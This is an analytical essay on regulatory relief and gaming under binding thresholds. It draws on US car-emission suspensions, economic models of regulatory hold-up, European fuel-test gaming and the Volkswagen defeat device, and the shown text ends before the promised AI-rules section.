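# Waivers and gaming in regulation with binding thresholds, and what they imply for AI rules

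## Binding thresholds and the ways rules grant relief from them

A waiver is an official decision that frees a named party or a group from a legal duty, usually for a limited time. Waivers matter most where a law sets a binding threshold, a number or stated condition that triggers a duty or prohibition once someone reaches it. Car emission limits, biofuel quotas, government deficit ceilings and export limits on AI chips all have this form, and all offer some kind of relief. Relief spares people absurd burdens in cases the drafters did not foresee, but it also gives every regulated party a reason to seek relief instead of complying.

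### Why lawmakers regulate by proxy

Few thresholds measure harm itself. In *Gaming the Past*, Ruhl and Salzman (2011) invent an air pollutant, Dimethyl Terrible, and list the ways Congress could write the same policy towards it. Congress could require emissions to fall to a level that protects public health, to the level the best available technology achieves, or to the point where benefits most exceed costs. It could also set a flat limit of 200 tons in 2020, or require a cut of seven per cent from the 1990 level.

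The public-health version comes closest to the purpose but is probably the hardest to enforce, because an inspector would first have to settle how much of the gas makes people ill. A threshold in tons is easier to enforce. Tonnage is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that lawmakers use in place of the harm or risk they care about. With a good proxy, a company knows before it acts whether the duty applies, two inspectors reach the same answer, and a judge can check that answer. Some AI laws count the computing operations used to train a model for much the same reason, since no one can directly measure how dangerous the model is.

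A threshold based on a proxy misclassifies some parties close to it. The Affordable Care Act, the American health-insurance law of 2010, requires employers with fifty or more full-time employees to provide health insurance. If headcount is a proxy for the ability to pay, the rule misclassifies both a rich firm with 49 employees, which is exempt, and a struggling firm with 50, which is not. Some of the demand for relief comes from parties like the struggling firm. The rest comes from parties that the threshold classifies correctly but that would rather not pay.

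### Five forms of relief

*Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) divides relief in American law into two kinds. A "carveout" is part of the rule's text and covers anyone who meets its conditions. An agency grants a "dispensation" later, case by case, and the rule still applies to everyone else. This division is enough for a lawyer asking what an agency may do, but a finer one helps in following how firms react.

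| Form | Who decides | On what ground | For how long | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | An official, usually on application | The official's judgement of the case | Usually a fixed period | The US aviation regulator lets a drone operator depart from a flight rule after showing that its own method is as safe |
| Exemption | The rule's authors; sometimes an official who checks the conditions | Conditions stated in advance | As long as the conditions hold, or to a set date | Employers with fewer than fifty full-time employees owe no health coverage |
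| Escape clause | The bound party invokes it, often subject to review | A stated kind of shock | Until the shock passes or a time limit runs out | A country raises trade barriers when imports seriously injure one of its industries |
| Delayed deadline | The legislature or the regulator | Lack of readiness, or a change of policy | To the new date | In 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) extended compliance deadlines for coal-ash disposal |
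| Non-enforcement | The regulator, sometimes silently | Any ground, or none stated | Until the regulator changes course | The US securities regulator promises in a letter not to act against a company's digital-coin offering |

Official labels are a poor guide to these differences. Agencies call individual relief a waiver, an exception, a variance, an exemption or a licence, and Coglianese and colleagues advise looking at what the decision does. The line between a waiver and an exemption is particularly hard to draw. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, describes a variance under the Clean Water Act for dischargers whose compliance would cause "substantial and widespread economic and social impacts". The condition is set in advance, as in an exemption, but someone still has to decide what counts as substantial.

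An exemption with a clear condition encourages firms to change themselves to meet it. A waiver depends on an official's judgement, so it rewards firms for trying to persuade the official. Delaying a rule relieves every firm, so those that invested early in compliance gain no advantage. Firms that expect a delay may hold back investment until the regulator has no choice but to relax the rule, a tactic known as regulatory hold-up.

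Escape clauses come mostly from treaties, where no regulator stands above the parties. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* sorts treaty flexibility by whether one state acts alone or the parties decide together, and by the stage of the treaty's life at which they act. It also includes informal practices such as non-compliance, which some scholars he cites regard as a useful safety valve. Domestic non-enforcement also needs no clause, since the US Supreme Court treats an agency's decision not to pursue a particular party as inherently discretionary.

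How long relief lasts gets too little attention. A sunset is a date on which relief ends unless someone renews it, and relief without one can continue for decades after the reasons for it have gone. In 1973 the EPA exempted ships from a water-pollution requirement because, as one of its officials later explained, the matter had not seemed important. Ocean-going ships kept emptying ballast water into the Great Lakes and introduced the zebra mussels that now clog municipal pipes there.

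### How much relief there is, and who checks it

Until 2021 nobody had counted relief from rules across American federal law. Researchers at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University had counted restrictions. Their dataset, RegData, tallies the terms "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required" in federal regulations. They found that the total had risen by nearly 20 per cent since 1997 and cited the increase as a warning against further regulation.

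Coglianese and colleagues copied the method and added a second list of five relieving words: "waive", "exclude", "except", "exempt" and "variance". They considered nineteen candidates and dropped ambiguous ones such as "permit", which as a noun usually signals a duty. They then searched by computer for all ten terms and their inflected forms in the Federal Register (the government's daily record of regulatory documents), the Code of Federal Regulations and the United States Code. Two coders with legal training read a random sample of 75 imposing and 75 relieving words in context to check that they meant what the lists implied. The computer search found about one relieving word for every five to six imposing words.

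A word count measures how often a word appears but is a poor guide to its effect, since a single "shall" or "except" can bind or exempt an entire industry. The study argues, with good reason, that the ratio understates relief. One clause that authorises waivers may support hundreds of them, agencies seldom publish individual waivers in the texts searched, and silent non-enforcement leaves no words to count. The study does establish that measuring regulation only by its "musts" misses the relief written into the same texts.

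More importantly, agencies generally face less oversight when they lift a rule than when they impose one. The procedures are less demanding, and courts review the decision less closely. Constitutional doctrine requires Congress to provide an "intelligible principle" when it gives an agency power to impose duties, but clauses that authorise relief often contain little or no such guidance. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, may waive any provision of its rules for "good cause". In *Unrules Can Unravel Business Regulations*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters call the resulting danger "unregulatory capture", in which a business that could not defeat a rule in public gets released from it in private.

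The best-known example of such relief is the shortened route by which most medical devices in the United States reach the market. It is open to products "substantially equivalent" to one already approved. Only about 1 per cent of all devices go through full premarket approval, so the exception has become the normal route. Devices that took the shortened route accounted for about 70 per cent of recalls of high-risk devices between 2005 and 2009. That share alone does not show whether the route lets through worse products, because the comparison also depends on how many high-risk devices took each route.

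### Is broad waiver power a good thing?

American lawyers have argued over waiver powers since about 2010, when Congress included them in several very large statutes. David Barron and Todd Rakoff defend these powers in *In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013). By "big waiver" they mean that Congress writes detailed requirements but also lets an agency set aside the central ones. In their view, the usual alternative is a vague statute that leaves the agency to invent the policy, or no statute at all. A detailed default records Congress's preferences and gives everyone a baseline for judging what the agency does later. The waiver power also lets an agency update old law while Congress is deadlocked. Sagy (2014) replies in *A Better Defense of Big Waiver*, which also defends the device but looks for better grounds.

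Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, opens its review of Barron and Rakoff's article with the Obama administration's 2012 offer to waive some federal welfare requirements for states. To qualify, a state had to have an alternative programme for raising employment among the poor. The administration saw the waivers as room to experiment, but Mitt Romney's presidential campaign called them an illegal end to the work requirements of the 1990s reform.

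Epstein (2011) had already made the case against waiver power in *Government by Waiver*. He accepts that a complex society will always have hard cases that call for exceptions, but he objects to how the power to grant them changes the relationship between firms and the state. People notice coercion and resist it, he argues, whereas a firm that needs a favour has every reason to keep quiet. A drug company with several applications before the Food and Drug Administration will not sue over one of them if officials can slow down the rest. Officials can also grant relief in exchange for things they had no authority to demand. In Epstein's example, a city drops its requirement for low-rent flats if the developer pays for a school or a train station.

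Epstein's main example is the Affordable Care Act. By early March 2011 the health department had granted 1,040 one-year waivers to organisations offering "mini-med" plans, which give part-time workers very basic cover and together covered more than two million people. Epstein asks what happened to employers without the staff or connections to apply, and what waiver holders would have to concede when the year ended. Those are fair questions, but he has no figures for refusals or for firms that never applied. The recipients he names include PepsiCo, Foot Locker, a large charity and local branches of the Teamsters union, a group too mixed to prove favouritism. His point about the drug company is stronger because it rests on incentives that anyone can check.

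The two sides are partly discussing different things. Barron and Rakoff are concerned with how Congress and the agencies share power, while Epstein is concerned with how a single firm deals with a single official. A waiver power can help a deadlocked legislature and still make companies servile. The worry is also not confined to one political camp. Coglianese and colleagues describe how President Trump, shortly after taking office in 2017, ordered agencies to "waive, defer, grant exemptions from, or delay" provisions of the same health law, which he wanted Congress to repeal.

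Epstein's preferred solution is a much smaller state. Short of that, he wants judges to strike down conditions unrelated to the application. He also draws on an old principle for monopolists, under which the party in control must waive a requirement for everyone or for no one. Applied strictly, this principle would abolish individual relief, even in hard cases. Economists and political scientists instead address favouritism by attaching a burden to relief and letting each party decide whether to accept it.

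### What relief should cost

The standard model comes from trade policy. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, define an escape clause as a provision that lets a country suspend its concessions without violating or ending the agreement. They ask when two governments would want one.

In each period both governments do well if both keep trade barriers low. Each would do better still by raising its own while the other holds back. How much better depends on pressure from domestic firms, which moves unpredictably. Call the gain from breaking the agreement in a given period B. Without an escape clause, the threat that keeps the governments honest is that one breach ends cooperation for good. That threat works only if the largest possible temptation is smaller than the value of all future cooperation:

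B(max) < [δ / (1 − δ)] × (P − N)

Here P is a government's average payoff per period under cooperation, N is its payoff when both governments protect their industries, and δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. If the condition fails, a bad enough shock ends the agreement.

Suppose an escape clause lets a government raise its barriers for one period, pay a penalty k, and return in good standing. The government keeps its commitment when B is below k and uses the clause when B is higher. Let K be the penalty at which a government would be indifferent between using the clause and leaving the agreement permanently. If k is above K, governments never use the clause, and a severe shock ends the agreement just as it would without one. If k is close to zero, governments use the clause all the time, and the agreement survives but achieves little.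 Both governments are therefore better off agreeing in advance on a moderate penalty.

The same reasoning applies to firms under a domestic rule. Suppose compliance would cost two of ten firms 100 each and the other eight 20 each. The regulator offers relief at a price, and each firm either complies or pays for relief, whichever is cheaper. The last two columns show the benefit to society after compliance costs, first if each complying firm prevents harm worth 60, then if it prevents harm worth 150. Firms pay the price as a fee to the treasury, so it transfers money without destroying any.

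| Price of relief | Firms that claim it | Firms that comply | Total compliance cost | Net benefit, harm of 60 | Net benefit, harm of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 8 | 160 | 320 | 1,040 |
| 150 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 240 | 1,140 |

If relief is free, every firm takes it and the rule has no effect. At a price of 50, only the two firms in real difficulty buy relief. Any price between 20 and 100 has the same result, and the regulator does not need to know which firms those are. At 150 no firm buys relief, which is wasteful if a firm must spend 100 to prevent damage of 60, but not if the damage prevented is 150. The article in Resources similarly concludes that exemptions from pollution rules are most likely to help society where one inflexible limit covers very different polluters, some of whom pay more to cut emissions than the cuts are worth. Temporary exemptions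 can also make sense while control technology is still improving. Many of the laws it surveys, however, require no analysis of whether a given exemption helps anyone but its holder.

Two complications matter in practice. First, firms have a third option, comparable to leaving the treaty: they can close, break the rule, or campaign against it. Suppose this costs a firm 80. If relief is priced at 50, the two high-cost firms still buy it. At 150, they choose the third option, so the regulator receives no payment from them and faces their opposition. Second, regulators seldom charge a fee for relief. Applicants instead spend money and time on lawyers, paperwork and waiting, and that effort is lost. If the two firms each spend 50 on their applications, the net benefit in the middle row (with harm of 60) drops from 320 to 220, slightly worse than granting no relief.

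Trade history fits the model reasonably well. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war treaty on trade barriers, a country that used the main escape clause had to prove serious injury to its industry and either compensate its partners or face retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner count 150 uses between 1950 and 1994. Anti-dumping duties, which a country may impose on goods sold below fair value, required no such compensation, and governments have invoked them more than two thousand times since 1970. Negotiators in the Uruguay Round, which created the World Trade Organization, responded to this imbalance by removing the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape-clause measure and banning the informal export restraints that countries had been using as a substitute.

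These figures are not conclusive, because anti-dumping cases rest on a different legal ground and firms may have found them easier to win. Rosendorff and Milner reply that they were easier to win because the government gave up less by granting them. Either way, parties with several routes to relief used the least burdensome one, so a designer achieves little by carefully setting the burden of one route while leaving another open.

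### Gaming, bunching and drift

Most waiver systems set no price in this sense. They grant relief to anyone who passes a test, such as one for hardship, so the regulator has to find out each firm's costs without a price to reveal them. In the example, each of the eight low-cost firms could save 20 by posing as a firm with costs of 100, and each knows its own books better than the regulator does. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger 2005) studies the equivalent problem between states, where each government alone knows how much political pressure it is under.

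Gaming means changing what is measured, reported or claimed to gain relief or avoid a duty, without serving the rule's purpose. Examples include inflating a hardship claim and redesigning a product to score well on the proxy while doing the same harm. Ruhl and Salzman show that rule-makers engage in gaming too. They find that when a rule uses a past condition as its baseline, rule-makers have leeway in choosing the date, the quantity measured and the permitted deviation. In 1988, presidential candidate George H. W. Bush made a strict-sounding promise of "no net loss" of American wetlands, but the baseline was very low because the contiguous states had already lost roughly half of theirs.

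Bunching is an unusual cluster of firms or products just on the favourable side of a threshold. If the health-insurance duty starts at fifty employees, and a chart of firm sizes slopes gently downwards except for a spike at 49, some firms have probably stopped hiring, split themselves in two or misreported their numbers. Analysts estimate the effect by drawing the smooth curve they would expect without the rule and counting the excess above it. The spike shows that firms responded to the threshold, but not necessarily by gaming it. A factory that cuts its emissions to just under the limit also adds to a cluster, and that is what lawmakers wanted. Analysts can tell the two apart only if they know whether the harm changed along with the proxy.

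Drift is slower and needs no trickery. The gap between what a rule says and what it requires in practice widens as waivers become routine or violations go unanswered. Ben-Shahar (1999), in *Rights Eroding by Past Breach*, illustrates this with a child whose bedtime is eight o'clock. A parent who allows one late night to avoid missing a television programme makes the next one harder to refuse. But a parent who foresees this has more reason to be strict tonight. Ben-Shahar proves that under simple assumptions these two effects cancel exactly, and the burden of enforcing the rule determines how late the child stays up on average.

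He offers the result as a benchmark and spends much of the article on the conditions under which it fails, but it is still a useful guide to where to look. Enforcement is expensive for a regulator with few staff facing firms that can litigate for years, so it will let more pass, whatever the statute provides. It also doesn't always have the parent's stake in what happens tomorrow night, because the officials who grant this year's waiver may well have left by the time granting it has become a habit.

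## Car emission rules: suspended deadlines and gamed tests

At the end of 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require a cut in car pollution that no production car could yet achieve. From model year 1975, new cars had to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. A limit on nitrogen oxides was to follow in model year 1976. The EPA translated the 1975 requirement into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile.

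Earlier federal law had set limits that existing technology could meet, and progress had been slow. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the case was settled. Congress now set the limit first and left the industry to work out how to meet it, an approach known as technology-forcing.

### The one-year suspension

Congress also allowed for the possibility that the industry would fail. A carmaker could ask the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year, and the agency had 60 days to answer. The D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the appeals ruling that settled how the clause worked, sets out its four conditions. The head of the EPA could grant a suspension only if he determined that:

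- it was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- "all good faith efforts" had been made to meet the limits;
- the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to comply in time;
- a study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with other information, had not indicated that such technology was available.

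This waiver had a strict time limit. Its third and fourth conditions were awkward because they made relief depend on the absence of a technology that the applicants themselves were supposed to develop. Only the good-faith condition prevented a company from getting relief without having tried very hard.

Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester (a maker of trucks and farm machinery), Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. The EPA gathered data on 500 test vehicles. The most promising ones used a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Only one car's measured emissions were within both limits, and no car had been driven the 50,000 miles over which the law required cars to stay within them.

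William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, nevertheless refused all five applications in May 1972, relying on a forecast. His staff took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, adjusted them for factors such as lead in the petrol, and multiplied them by a "deterioration factor" to predict emissions at 50,000 miles. On these predictions the companies could probably comply by 1975, so they had not shown that the technology was unavailable.

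### Who has to prove what

Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester appealed, and in February 1973 the court sent the decision back. But it agreed with the EPA that "available" technology did not have to be available already in 1972. Carmakers could keep improving their systems during the two years before production, so the agency was entitled to consider what would be available by then.

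The parties disputed who had to prove that such a forecast was sound, and the court divided the burden. The companies had to produce test data, because they had it, and show that they more likely than not could not comply, which is the ordinary civil standard. They had done so by showing that their actual cars failed. To overcome those results with a prediction, the EPA had to show that its method was reliable.

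The EPA's method was flawed. For Ford, the agency used a deterioration factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. A car emitting 0.30 grams at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor and 0.75 under the Academy's, and the legal limit was between the two. The EPA based its forecast for the three largest American carmakers on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. General Motors had done little testing of the best type of catalyst, so the agency took the untreated exhaust of a General Motors car and assumed that a converter tested mainly on Fords would clean it equally well.

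The court also thought that wrongly refusing a suspension would do more harm than wrongly granting one. An EPA official had argued the opposite at the hearings, because a wrongful refusal could be corrected later by relaxing the limits, whereas a wrongful suspension could not be undone. The judges reasoned that a one-year delay would do little environmental harm, because 1974 cars already emitted 80 per cent less hydrocarbon and 69 per cent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. They considered closing the car industry unthinkable, so a wrongful refusal would probably end in a last-minute relaxation of the limits, which would hurt the company that had done most to comply.

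That company seemed to be Ford. It had concentrated on the type of catalyst the EPA considered most effective, while General Motors had worked mainly on another. Cleaner cars at the time accelerated less well and were harder to drive. If the EPA relaxed the limits in 1974 to help a company that had fallen behind, Ford would have paid for equipment that made its cars less attractive than its rivals' cars.

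This argument is persuasive for deciding early, but less so for deciding in the applicants' favour. A company that holds all the test data can satisfy the court's first requirement by failing its own tests. Good faith was the only condition aimed at deliberate delay, and it played no part in the outcome because the EPA had expressly declined to decide whether the companies had met it. The judges noted that a finding of bad faith would have changed matters.

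The majority also defended relief in principle, reasoning that firm and even drastic rules are fairer if they have a "safety valve" and that one year of flexibility would strengthen the absolute deadline of 1976. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed that the case should go back but doubted that judges could evaluate deterioration factors at all. He would have required the EPA to open its method to challenge and cross-examination before deciding.

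International Harvester asked for a suspension covering only its own vehicles, because its light trucks needed powerful engines for towing and hauling and could not meet the limits. The court refused because that would have given the company an advantage over competitors. Instead, it ruled that Congress had meant the 1975 limits for passenger cars, so they did not apply to any manufacturer's light trucks.

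### A suspension with conditions

Ruckelshaus held more hearings and granted the suspension on 11 April 1973. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints his reasons. He saw three options: require catalysts on practically all 1975 cars, give the industry another year without them, or require them on some cars. He chose the last, using California, which had long set stricter limits than the federal government and accounted for about a tenth of new-car sales.

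| Limits in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars (approximate emissions) | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, outside California | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975, now suspended | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Even outside California, the interim limits cut permitted hydrocarbons by half and carbon monoxide by almost half. In California, Ruckelshaus meant the limits to be strict enough that every new passenger car would need a catalyst. Ford and General Motors had proposed introducing catalysts there first, and he said he was holding them to it. His main worry was that switching all models in a single year could cause parts shortages and faulty assembly. Each manufacturer would now learn to mass-produce catalysts on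 a limited scale before using them everywhere.

The suspension excused companies from the part of the duty they said they could not meet but, unlike a simple postponement, still made them buy the equipment, train the workers and discover the faults. After a year of that, companies would find it much harder to claim that the technology was unavailable.

But the absolute deadline of 1976 did not hold, because both the EPA and Congress postponed the limits further. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes a series of technical assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975 at which the EPA tried to decide whether to suspend the standards. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* reports that when Congress amended the act that year, standards remained unmet, deadlines had moved back and court disputes had severely hampered enforcement. The court had wrongly expected a limited safety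 valve to protect the final deadline.

### Yao's model of regulatory hold-up

The economist Dennis Yao offered an explanation in a 1988 model of car emission control, which Puller (2006) summarises in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*. A regulator sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet at reasonable cost, but it cannot commit to enforcing the standard later. The industry, which Yao treats as a single decision-maker, chooses how much to invest in research. The regulator doesn't know how much the industry could achieve if it tried, so a poor result may mean either that the problem is hard or that the industry didn't try hard enough. Under these conditions the industry invests too little.

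An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that meeting the standard is worth 100 to society. The industry can spend 30 on research now, after which compliance will cost another 40. Without the research, it can still comply at the deadline through emergency measures, such as withdrawing most of its models, at a cost of 150.

| Research beforehand? | Decision at the deadline | Cost to the industry | Net benefit to society |
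|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Enforce | 70 | 30 |
| No | Enforce | 150 | −50 |
| No | Grant relief | 0 | 0 |

At the deadline, the regulator's decision depends on whether the industry has done the research. If it has, the regulator enforces the rule, because the benefit of 100 exceeds the remaining cost of 40. If it has not, enforcement would cost 150 for the same benefit, so the regulator grants relief. The industry can foresee this. It would pay 70 in total, including the research, if it prepared to comply, and nothing if it did not. It therefore does no research, and society loses a net benefit of 30.

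The regulator would like to promise that it will enforce the deadline in every case. If the industry believed that promise, it would do the research, since 70 is less than 150. But everyone knows that when the deadline arrives, keeping the promise would do more harm than good. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent.

The promise can work even if the industry doesn't fully believe it. If the industry expects enforcement with probability q, doing nothing costs it 150q on average, so research is cheaper once q exceeds 70/150, or about 47 per cent. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, models a similar uncertainty. In his model, the agency always wants to enforce the rule because its budget depends on a congressional committee that cares about it. The president may prefer to grant relief but may be too weak or too busy to make the agency grant it, and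 the firm doesn't know which kind of president it faces.

Kleit lets the firm improve its product early, at a cost of aF² for an improvement of size F, or late, at a cost of bH² for an improvement of size H. Late improvement is usually dearer, so b is larger than a. A president who grants relief lowers the standard to whatever the firm has already achieved plus a fixed amount of late work. If relief is certain, early work therefore saves the firm nothing. If p is the probability of relief, the firm in the last round of the game does this fraction of the early work that would be best for society:

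k = (1 − p)(a + b) / [a + (1 − p)b]

When late improvement is three times as costly as early improvement (b = 3a), the formula gives the following figures.

| Chance of relief | Share of the best level of early work that the firm does |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 100% | 0% |

The firm does most of the early work even when it has an even chance of relief, because being unprepared would be so expensive. Investment collapses only when relief is close to certain. If this is roughly right, an occasional waiver does limited damage, and the danger is that regulators grant waivers so regularly that firms are almost sure of getting one.

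Kleit's full game has two rounds, so the president has a reason to think about that record. If he grants relief in the first round, he reveals that he can override the agency, and the firm then does no early work in the second. A president who looks ahead may therefore refuse relief when the firm has fallen only slightly short. If the shortfall is large, the immediate harm from enforcement outweighs his concern about the next round, and he grants relief. Perversely, a firm that has prepared badly enough has a better chance of relief than one that has nearly succeeded.

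Both models assume effectively one firm. Puller considers competing firms and shows that a company with a cheap way to comply may want a strict standard, because complying will cost its rivals more. In the example, suppose one of two carmakers could do the research and comply for 35. If this persuaded the regulator to enforce the standard, the carmaker would win 50 worth of business from its unprepared rival and come out 15 ahead. Puller finds that this incentive can offset the incentive to hold back, and that a regulator free to adjust the standard may even obtain more clean technology than one that commits to a standard in advance.

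The appliance maker Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules. DuPont planned to stop producing ozone-destroying chemicals ahead of schedule, and some analysts suspected that it hoped to speed up regulation and hurt competitors without substitutes. In both cases, the company could profit only if the regulator enforced the tougher rule. The judges in International Harvester feared that the regulator would instead relax the rule, leaving Ford with the cost of complying. Frequent relief therefore rewards firms that hold back and removes the reward for moving ahead of the industry.

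### Does the model fit the carmakers?

There is some evidence that carmakers delayed progress on emission controls. Puller reports that several analysts blamed the carmakers' foot-dragging for delays of several years in the 1970s. The 1969 conspiracy suit shows that the Justice Department suspected joint delay even before there was a suspension clause to exploit. In his 1972 decision, Ruckelshaus also criticised the carmakers for keeping their suppliers at arm's length, which he thought might be holding back progress.

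Later episodes followed a similar course. Kleit describes how carmakers petitioned in 1984 and 1985 for relief from fuel-economy standards set under a law Congress had passed a decade earlier. By the time the government granted it, the model years were beginning and the companies could have complied only by restricting which cars they sold. California adopted a zero-emission vehicle requirement in 1990 but, Puller notes, rolled back the schedule several times because few such vehicles were commercially feasible.

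None of this proves that the companies deliberately withheld effort. Companies also miss deadlines and ask for more time when the technology is difficult. The best independent evidence from 1972 was the Academy's report, which concluded that the necessary technology was not yet available, although the larger manufacturers might manage it under certain conditions. An observer who sees only a missed deadline cannot tell whether the problem was hard or the company held back, and Yao attributes this same difficulty to the regulator.

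The catalytic converter fits less well with the simple version of the model, in which the industry does nothing and avoids the standards for good. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) records that in 1975, the year of the original deadline, manufacturers introduced a catalyst that controlled hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. A three-way catalyst that also controlled nitrogen oxides followed in 1981. Kleit makes the same objection, that the companies complained and won some delay but eventually installed the devices.

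Part of the explanation is that firms in the industry made decisions separately. Specialist firms such as Engelhard had catalysts to sell, and the EPA subpoenaed test results from them as well as from the carmakers. The Japanese companies Honda and Toyo Kogyo were preparing cars with new engines that needed no catalyst. An American manufacturer could hold back its own research but could not stop others from showing what was possible. The conditions attached to the 1973 suspension also mattered, because they made companies build catalyst cars for California whatever they thought of the national deadline.

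The industry's forecasts of harm also proved exaggerated. Carmakers typically oppose such rules as too expensive or technically impossible, according to a later study for the California Air Resources Board, the state's clean-air regulator. The study examined 1975 and 1979 to 1981, when sharply tighter standards required costly new equipment, and found only a minor effect on total new-car sales. This is weak evidence about what would have happened under the original limits, because the government had softened them by then.

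The evidence suggests that the suspension clause delayed the industry's compliance but did not prevent it. Economists have also looked for ways to remove the incentive to delay. Gersbach and Glazer show in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* that an emissions tax alone may fail, since firms can still force the government to abandon the policy by refusing to invest. Tradable permits can succeed because a firm that cuts its emissions can sell its spare permits to those that have not, so each firm gains by investing while the others hold out.

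### When the test improves and the car does not

A company that cannot delay a deadline can try to game the test instead. European rules have given carmakers strong reasons to do so since 2007, when the European Union announced limits on the carbon dioxide emitted by new cars. Over the next few years, many member countries also began taxing cars by their emissions. All these policies relied on the same laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle. A car's carbon dioxide emissions are directly proportional to the fuel it burns, so a car that scored well on one also scored well on the other.

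Reynaert and Sallee (2016), in *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, compared those test scores with drivers' real fuel consumption. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Their data covered fuel purchases and distances for more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands over twelve years. For each model and year, they calculated the percentage by which real fuel consumption exceeded the official figure.

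The gap between official and real fuel consumption was small and fairly stable for cars released before the new policies. It then rose sharply, exceeding 50 per cent for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the apparent improvement in fuel economy was false. For example, if a typical car's official consumption fell from 7 to 5 litres per 100 kilometres while its real consumption fell from 7.7 to 7, only 0.7 litres of the 2-litre official improvement would be real, and the other 65 per cent would be false. Extrapolated to all of Europe and valued at $40 per ton of carbon, the missing savings came to $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014.

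Much of the gaming required no forged results. Independent facilities ran the tests, but carmakers paid them and chose how to prepare the car. They could fit special low-resistance tyres, take out optional equipment to save weight, remove the mirrors and tape over the seams in the bodywork. The test then gave a correct measurement of a car that differed from the ones on sale.

The timing is the strongest reason to think the policies widened the gap. The test was in use throughout the period, and consumer labels showed its results even when fuel was expensive in the early 2000s, yet the gap widened only after regulation and taxes depended on the score. The gap was also similar for all carmakers, which suggests a common incentive rather than one dishonest company. Some of the increase could have a cause other than gaming, because an engine technology may save more fuel in a gentle laboratory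 cycle than on a motorway. Regulators would have the same problem in either case, because the test had become a less reliable measure of actual emissions.

### Why buyers did not object

Reynaert and Sallee explain why customers may not punish a company whose cars use 50% more fuel than advertised. In their model, a buyer cares about a car's price plus its lifetime fuel costs. The buyer sees the official rating but not the true consumption, and may recognize some, all or none of the gaming.

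Without regulation, gaming leads buyers to choose cars they would not have chosen with honest information, and it lets manufacturers charge more for fuel efficiency the cars don't have. In a simulation of the European market, gaming that lowered apparent fuel costs by 5 per cent left buyers €25 worse off per car, mostly because of the higher price.

Regulation reverses the price effect because the carmaker now has to improve its average rating. Doing so honestly means steering customers towards cars they like less or charging more for the ones they want, and gaming avoids much of this. Buyers still make mistakes about fuel, but they lose far less from those mistakes than they gain from the gaming. In the simulation with a required 5 per cent improvement, gaming left buyers about €200 per car better off than honest compliance did.

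That figure leaves out the damage from the extra carbon dioxide. Reynaert and Sallee think buyers as a group would prefer to stop the gaming once they counted that damage, although each would rather have the cheaper car and let others protect the climate. The estimate also depends on a model of demand and assumes a short period in which carmakers comply by changing which cars they sell. Developing better engines over a decade might cost buyers less and narrow the advantage of gaming.

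This result matters for enforcement because the buyer and the seller both gain from the false rating, while the people harmed are third parties. Ordinary false advertising harms buyers, who can complain, switch brands or sue. Competition makes the problem worse, because regulation roughly tripled the profit that a single carmaker could make by gaming while all the others stayed honest. A fuel tax would give drivers good reason to resent a misleading rating, because they would pay tax on every litre.

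In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. This was fraud, whereas taping over a car's seams before a test exploited latitude in the procedure. Prosecution can deter hidden software, but to stop carmakers exploiting loose procedures, regulators have to test cars as people drive them.

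### Making the car heavier

A manufacturer can game a rule while keeping the test result accurate by changing something else the rule takes into account, such as the car's weight. Many fuel-economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars so that manufacturers of large vehicles can meet them. The European standard does this, as MIT's *abatement strategies and cost environmental regulation* explains. Japan's targets also depended on weight, but they changed in steps, so a few extra kilograms could move a car into an easier class.

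Suppose cars lighter than 1,200 kilograms must travel at least 16 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and cars at or above that weight only 14. A car that weighs 1,190 kilograms and travels 15 fails. Its manufacturer could improve the engine, or it could add 10 kilograms of equipment so that the lower standard applies. Adding the weight is cheap and legal, but the car then burns slightly more fuel than before.

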